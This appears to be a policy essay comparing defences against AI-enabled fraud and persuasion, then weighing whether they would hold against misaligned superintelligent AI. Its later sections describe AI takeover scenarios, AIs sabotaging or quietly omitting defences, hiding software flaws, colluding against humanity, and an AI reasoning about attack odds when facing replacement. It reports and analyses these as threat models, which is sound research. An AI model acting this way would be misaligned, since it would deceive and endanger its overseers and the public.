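Watermarks fail in several ways. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that SynthID's detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google-made image, and that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. In August 2026 Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. A criminal can also use a free model that adds no watermark. Watermarks therefore help label what ordinary people make and share, but they are much less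 useful against anyone determined to deceive.

Proof of personhood instead checks whether an account belongs to a real and distinct person. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which a trusted issuer would give to each person once. The holder could prove to a website that she has one without revealing who she is. Someone who wanted 10,000 fake accounts would need 10,000 people's credentials. At $20 each, those would cost $200,000, while opening the accounts might otherwise cost almost nothing. The credentials would limit the number of accounts, but people could sell or lend them, and they wouldn't show whether the holder or an AI wrote a message.

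### A cloned voice asks for a bank transfer

Suppose someone clones a chief executive's voice from a recorded speech, then uses it to call an employee in the company's finance department and ask her to send $400,000 to a new supplier within the hour.

The company could buy software to detect synthetic speech. Young and colleagues note that fake audio is hard to detect because voices, accents, languages and recording quality vary so much, and phone lines compress the sound. The company could instead adopt a call-back rule, which requires employees to hang up and call the number in the company's own directory before changing any payment details, no matter who seems to be calling.

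To compare them, suppose that criminals make 100 such calls. A detector that catches 90% of clones lets 10 through, and if a new generator cuts the detection rate to 60%, it lets 40 through. If staff follow the call-back rule 95% of the time, five calls succeed however good the clone is, because the rule doesn't depend on the voice. To get past a check, a criminal would have to take over the executive's phone line or alter the directory, and a better voice model wouldn't help with either. The checks do take staff time. At five minutes a call, 2,000 checks a year take about 167 hours, and a flood of fake requests would take more.

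In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video meeting with deepfakes of his colleagues. He had been suspicious of the first message, but the meeting reassured him. Calling a colleague on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. The same year, a Ferrari executive got a call from someone using a clone of the chief executive's voice, and exposed the fraud by asking which book the chief executive had just recommended to him.

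The call-back rule doesn't help in the other 5% of cases, when staff skip it. A caller who can't fake the call-back can still argue for an exception, so the company has to make it clear that staff won't get into trouble for hanging up, even if the caller really is their boss. Banks can add a second approver, so that the caller has to persuade two people.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint since revised, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The debaters who took part had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up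 to £1,000.

| Human persuader | Points of opinion shifted, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. Their own improvement was too small to rule out chance. The last row uses a comparison within one study, which puts the lead before coaching at 6.0.

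In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It sent about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

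The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, which is far more attention than a campaign usually gets from a stranger. The experiments are strong evidence that AI argues better than people in text, but much weaker evidence of how many votes it could change. That probably depends on how often people talk to it.

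### Notes, warnings, training and AI checkers

Community Notes, the user-approved corrections that Buterin favours, have the most evidence from real use. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note cuts further growth in reposts by 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites two studies by the same researchers with conflicting results. One found 61% less spread, and the other found no effect on engagement.

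Timing could explain part of the disagreement. A note that halves later sharing prevents 10% of the total if it arrives when 80% of the sharing is over, and 40% if it arrives after 20%. A funder might therefore get more from speeding up notes than from making them more persuasive. Notes also don't seem to reform the users they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable change in what those users posted afterwards. And nobody can attach a public note to a private chatbot conversation, which is where the persuasion experiments took place.

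Warning labels from fact-checkers work reasonably well. In experiments that Cameron Martel and David Rand published in 2024, the labels cut belief in false posts by about 28% and sharing by about 25%. But Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when only some false headlines carry warnings, people find the unlabelled ones more believable. A platform that labels one AI image in seven may therefore be making the other six more believable.

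Media literacy training has modest effects. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that a short list of tips improved Americans' ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 26.5%, and some of the benefit lasted for weeks. The same tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Advice to check who else is reporting a story stays useful as new AI generators appear, unlike advice to look for odd hands or lips.

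AI assistants could check claims as fast as another AI makes them. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Matthew DeVerna and colleagues found the same year that an AI's fact-checks didn't improve people's judgement of headlines overall, partly because people doubted true headlines that it had wrongly labelled false. Assistants are also poor at recognising AI-generated video from the footage alone. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) found that three leading chatbots failed to recognise videos from OpenAI's Sora in 78% to 95% of prompts. An assistant that looks up sources seems more promising than one that examines only the footage, though its users depend on whoever controls it.

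### Which defences survive better generators

Detectors are the most exposed to improvements in generators, because they rely on flaws that developers are trying to remove. If a generator's output were statistically identical to real footage, no detector could do better than guessing, but generators haven't reached that point. People called videos from one free model fake about as rarely as they did real ones, yet three detectors scored 80% to 84% on the same model. Detectors still become less effective over time, so a funder who supports one should budget for retraining it every few months.

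Signatures and call-backs should stay effective much longer, since neither depends on how the content looks or sounds. Better AI could still threaten them indirectly, by helping criminals steal signing keys or break into phone accounts. Community Notes and source-checking fall in between, because a more realistic fake is no harder to refute, but volunteers can't refute a hundred times as many fakes.

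No comparable defense exists against persuasion. Limits on the speed and length of messages removed the AI's advantage in the experiment, but an attacker running his own model can ignore them, and a platform can enforce them only on accounts it knows to be automated. Personhood checks could reduce how many people an attacker reaches, and a good checking assistant could present the other side of the argument. Both are worth testing before anyone funds them on a large scale.

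### The cost in privacy and exclusion

Critics object that provenance could expose the people who most need protection. A signature that identified a photographer could get her arrested. Apple's design shows that signatures don't have to identify the photographer. Signing is optional and doesn't use location, and every finished image carries the same Apple signature, so the signature reveals nothing about the owner. But the user has to trust Apple, because Apple's servers have to receive the image to check it.

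Measures that protect privacy can also weaken security. C2PA made checks for revoked certificates optional partly to protect users, and it leaves some data, such as location, outside the signature so that people can remove it. Forgers can exploit both choices. Golaszewski and colleagues propose fixes that they believe would protect privacy at least as well.

Exclusion is harder to fix. Apple's system works only on its most expensive phones, and Sony charges American customers $24.99 a year for the licence alone, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. Someone who films police violence on a cheap phone will have an unsigned video, and officials will find that video easier to dismiss if viewers learn to distrust unsigned material. Platforms should therefore label unsigned files as unverified, never as probably fake. Funders could also support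 free tools such as ProofMode, a capture app that Gregory's colleagues helped develop for human rights work.

The objection is strongest against compulsory proof of personhood. An issuer has to make sure that nobody enrols twice, which usually means checking official documents or scanning bodies. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official identification. World, a company that scans irises for this purpose, has faced suspensions in countries including Spain and Kenya. Requiring such a credential to post online would silence many honest people without stopping determined attackers, who would rent one. The requirement is easier to justify where each person should count only once, as in a petition or a vote on a note, and where people can choose among several issuers. A call-back rule requires no new personal data.

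## Whether defences could hold against AI that outperforms people

The attackers discussed so far are people using AI. Many researchers also worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If a misaligned system outperformed people at almost everything, it could look for weaknesses in every defence at once, and people might be relying on it to run those defences.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In the worse one, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. A misaligned system called Consensus-1 ends up controlling both countries' AI. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect nearly everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray.

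### Buterin's case that defences could work

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from the scenario's rapid advances in AI. He sets aside whether AI will advance that quickly. In the scenario, people can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a year later they are no better protected against germs than they are today. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings.

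He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, telling infected people immediately so that they isolate could cut it threefold, and strengthening the body's own defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles. The estimate is optimistic, because a fourfold cut from cleaner air is a 75% reduction, and 40% was already ambitious for existing buildings. In a population without immunity, each measles case infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so only the upper part of his range would stop it.

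The defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose from an attack that only half works. Suppose it expects to get 70% of what it wants by waiting, and nothing if it attacks and fails. It should then attack only if its chance of success is above 70%. (An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would accept much worse odds.)

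Buterin names three preconditions for these defences to work:

- Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control must run physical security.
- The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once.
- It must be unable to persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves.

He thinks physical security could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. He is more confident about defending against hacking, because he expects developers with very capable AI to find all the important flaws in a program before they release it. He argues that if millions of superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep us alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes. That is a good reply to the scenario, but his evidence about real software is a trendline from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. He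 wants people to have loyal AI assistants that run on their own devices to protect them against persuasion, starting with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

The argument also depends on somebody building and installing the defences in time, and on the defenders having capable AI that is on their side.

### Replies about who controls the best AI

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that more time would help defenders, that a real conflict would probably be messier than the scenario, and that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack. He mainly objects to the premise that defenders have capable AI on their side. In the scenario's worse ending, nobody has learned to make AI loyal, so defenders have no loyal assistants. They have no strong rival AI to turn to either, because the leading companies have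 absorbed their competitors or driven them out of business. He thinks a friendly AI six months behind would probably lose. He also expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, so the most careful developer is unlikely to be in the lead.

Tom Davidson, replying in the comments, thinks a six-month gap matters less, because any AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. Their most important disagreement is probably about how much a research lead helps in the physical world, and nobody has good evidence about that.

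Kokotajlo also argues that local control and secure computers wouldn't be enough. Even if nobody could hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies.

Another commenter, abramdemski, disputes the assumption that somebody will build the defences. In the scenario, all the best AIs are on the same side, and people would ask them to design the filters and sensors. The AIs could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a bad version of it. More AI companies might not solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

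Davidson thinks people might notice such sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo replies that the AI would visibly fund many defensive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and that staff would never agree on what the omissions meant. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, points out that a whole company demanding these defences would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepts that this would be different from the situation he had imagined, in which leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees were worried.

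Davidson's test takes few resources and seems worth trying, but it can't reveal a defence that no human expert has thought of. People can more easily notice that a defence is badly built than that one is missing, at least when they can measure how well the defence works, as they can with an air filter.

Finnveden also doubts that several powerful AIs would keep each other in check. If all were misaligned, they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the AI platform Hugging Face, which is evidence that many copies of one system can act together. Rival companies' systems may find it harder to trust each other. Davidson suggests that one could expose the others in return for a reward from humans, but Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer a large enough one.

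Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, hadn't read Buterin's essay, but he asked in the same discussion why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the psychosis that chatbots can induce. He thinks people rarely build defences in advance, even when they could. His example supports this, because a lack of ability is probably not the whole explanation. Researchers had shown by 2024 that a chatbot can weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

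### Whether defences must succeed in every domain

Barnett and Scher (2025) accept in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that defences could limit the harm from both terrorists and misaligned AI, provided the defences worked in every relevant domain and people could block every weapon of mass destruction. They don't expect this to happen, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to stop, though they think defences might avert some of the risks. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the ability to halt advanced AI development everywhere.

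Defences that must hold in every domain need to be very reliable in each. If they had an independent 90% chance of holding in each of five domains, they would have only a 59% chance of holding in all five. Raising that to 90% would require about a 98% chance in each. The same applies to Buterin's three preconditions, because a failure in any one could undo the biological defences. If each independently had a 70% chance of holding, there would be about a one in three chance of all three holding.

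The requirement is too strict when an attacker has to succeed in several domains. To kill everyone, an AI might need to spread a disease, disable the sensors that would detect it, and hunt down the survivors. If defenders had an independent 50% chance of stopping each step, the AI would complete all three only one time in eight. So a funder needs to know whether success in one domain is enough for the attacker, as it might be with a sufficiently bad pathogen but usually isn't with a stolen password.

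Barnett and Scher also point out that threats of retaliation won't stop a suicidal terrorist, so defenders have to block the attack. They suggest adding strict controls on the supply chains for dangerous technologies, which would require much more government involvement than Buterin wants.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scenario itself. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. They expect companies to let an AI make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less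 important ones.

They therefore want resilience to be the main policy against catastrophic risks. A model that somebody asks to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for fraud, so they would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in email filters and browsers. They sort measures for resilience into four groups. Three of these should help whatever AI turns out to be:

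- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building up technical expertise, research and transparency
- preparing directly for harm, with early warning systems and defences against known risks.

The fourth group includes open models, more competition and a variety of regulators. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and would pursue them cautiously while preparing to change course.

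The economic part of their view has held up fairly well. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson found that employment and wages were still rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI, such as radiology. But he was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks. The two replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on the offence–defence balance and building resilience. They accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

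Slow adoption is bad for defence because it delays hospitals in installing a patch much more than it delays criminals in exploiting the flaw. The backlog of unpatched flaws from Anthropic's scans supports this. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI gives defenders useful tools, but many defenders are the slow adopters that their theory predicts.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments in which AI out-argued elite debaters don't refute this, because participants lost nothing by changing their opinions and people often give to charity anyway. But the results make it harder to dismiss persuasion as a threat.

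In June 2026 the United States tried the policy they oppose most, limiting who can obtain powerful AI. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, even those inside the country, from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. The restriction lasted 18 days, too short to show whether it would have kept dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it did show that a blunt restriction can also take tools away from defenders.

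Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting access to AI models can delay bad actors by a few months at most, because open-weight models quickly catch up with the restricted ones. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that such restrictions may divert money and political attention from upgrading vulnerable systems. But a few months would be valuable if organisations used them to install patches.

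The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also offers an explanation for why governments haven't invested more in resilience. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to work together and thousands of local organisations to act, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order. This is plausible, but it also suggests that the resilience the essay recommends will arrive late.

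In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He said he was not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry. Both could be right, since faster AI research wouldn't make a hospital replace its computers any sooner. But that would be especially dangerous, because new methods of attack would appear faster while defenders adopted new protections as slowly as before.

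We also can't infer AI's eventual effects from slow adoption. The blogger oliviahelens accepts in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035 but argues that AI could eventually change human life more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say they don't know what comes after the period they describe.

### Misuse by people and misaligned AI

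Narayanan and Kapoor expect the defences against misuse to protect people from misaligned AI as well. That is true of only some defences. A criminal normally has less computing power than the leading companies, and defenders can use AI at least as good as the criminal's. A misaligned AI, however, might be the best system in existence, and the defenders might be using copies of it.

| Defence | Against people who misuse AI | Against misaligned AI that outperforms people |
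| --- | --- | --- |
| Air cleaning and masks | Work against most airborne pathogens, including new ones | Still remove droplets, but the AI may choose another weapon or switch off the ventilation |
| AI that finds and repairs software flaws | Protects organisations that install the patches | Unreliable if the AI hides some of the flaws it finds |
| Screening DNA orders | Stops buyers who need an outside supplier | Does little if the AI controls a supplier or a laboratory |
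| Calling back on a known number | Exposes a cloned voice | Fails if the AI controls the phone network or has persuaded the real executive |
| Personal AI assistants | Can check claims and warn of fraud | Need a model that is not working with the attacker |
| Making a failed attack costly | Deters some criminals, but not suicidal terrorists | May deter an AI that would lose a strong position |

Simple physical defences that don't need AI to run them, such as pressure valves on water pipes, are the most likely to help in both cases. But no set of such defences could be relied on to stop a superintelligence, which could use methods nobody has prepared for.

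Even patchy defences can reduce the harm from people who misuse AI, because most attackers are not very capable and many attacks are survivable. Such defences might only delay defeat by a misaligned superintelligence, but they could still be useful earlier, when an AI is misaligned but not yet strong enough to defeat everyone. If a better-protected network forces such an AI to make more attempts, its developers have more chances to notice and shut it down.

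### Using AI to speed up the defences

If AI can speed up attacks, it can also speed up work on defence. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), proposes developing particular uses of AI sooner than companies would on their own. Some tools would help people anticipate dangers, for example by making forecasts or checking facts. Others would help them cooperate, by finding terms that rival countries could accept or by monitoring a treaty without revealing secrets. A third kind would address a specific danger, for example by detecting new pathogens or doing research on AI safety.

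Small gains in time can be important when capabilities are advancing quickly. If a dangerous capability is ten months away and the tool that counters it is twelve months away, speeding up the tool by three months means it arrives first. A funder can pay for the specialised data a model needs to learn a task, a good test of its performance, or software that makes it easier to use. Companies and governments can also reserve computing power for these tools. None of this requires a rival's agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this work.

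The proposal assumes that people can get honest help from AI on the most important tasks. The paper refers to forecasting systems trusted for their good track records, and to AI inspectors that wouldn't leak secrets. A track record is good evidence that a system is competent but weaker evidence that it is honest, because a misaligned AI waiting for an opportunity would do good work until the opportunity came. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of testing AI on less important decisions first has the same weakness.

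It therefore makes sense to do as much of this work as possible with models too weak to deceive their users, and to favour results that people can check. A program can check a proof about software, for example, but a forecast about an event ten years away, or a claim that a new training method makes AI safe, is much harder to check. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter in the discussion of Buterin's essay, warns that a superintelligence could exploit bugs even in programs that check proofs. If so, people should build and test those programs before anyone has a superintelligence.

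Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that better tools for cooperation could also help a small group seize power and keep it. A tool for negotiating between governments would probably work just as well for people planning a coup.

### Combining defence with delay

Buterin conceded in January 2025 that defence would not be enough if dangerous AI arrived within a few years. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he added that superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still if it arrived in thirty.

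The emergency cut in computing power that he proposed would apply only to industrial-scale AI chips, which would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could keep its own running while it stopped a rival's. Governments would build this system in advance and use it only if there were warning signs. Buterin worries that they would exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the likeliest source of a disaster. (Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis altogether.)

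Leaders of AI companies have since also called for a slower pace. In September 2026, in the same essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators whatever others did. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may find a reason to stop, but their presence alone doesn't slow development. Unlike Buterin's chips, these promises don't bind a company or an army that declines to take part.

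Delaying AI development would help with some of the objections to defence. Kokotajlo fears that a company which takes the time to make its AI trustworthy will fall behind, but if every developer had to pause, it could do that work without losing its place. A pause would also give researchers more time to learn how to tell whether an AI is honest, a problem that air filters and software patches don't solve.

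A pause of a year or two would be long enough to hand out respirators and replace many of the most vulnerable computers, but not to refit most buildings. A government would waste much of the pause if it spent the first year deciding what to buy, so it makes sense to write the specifications, test the equipment and sign the contracts beforehand.
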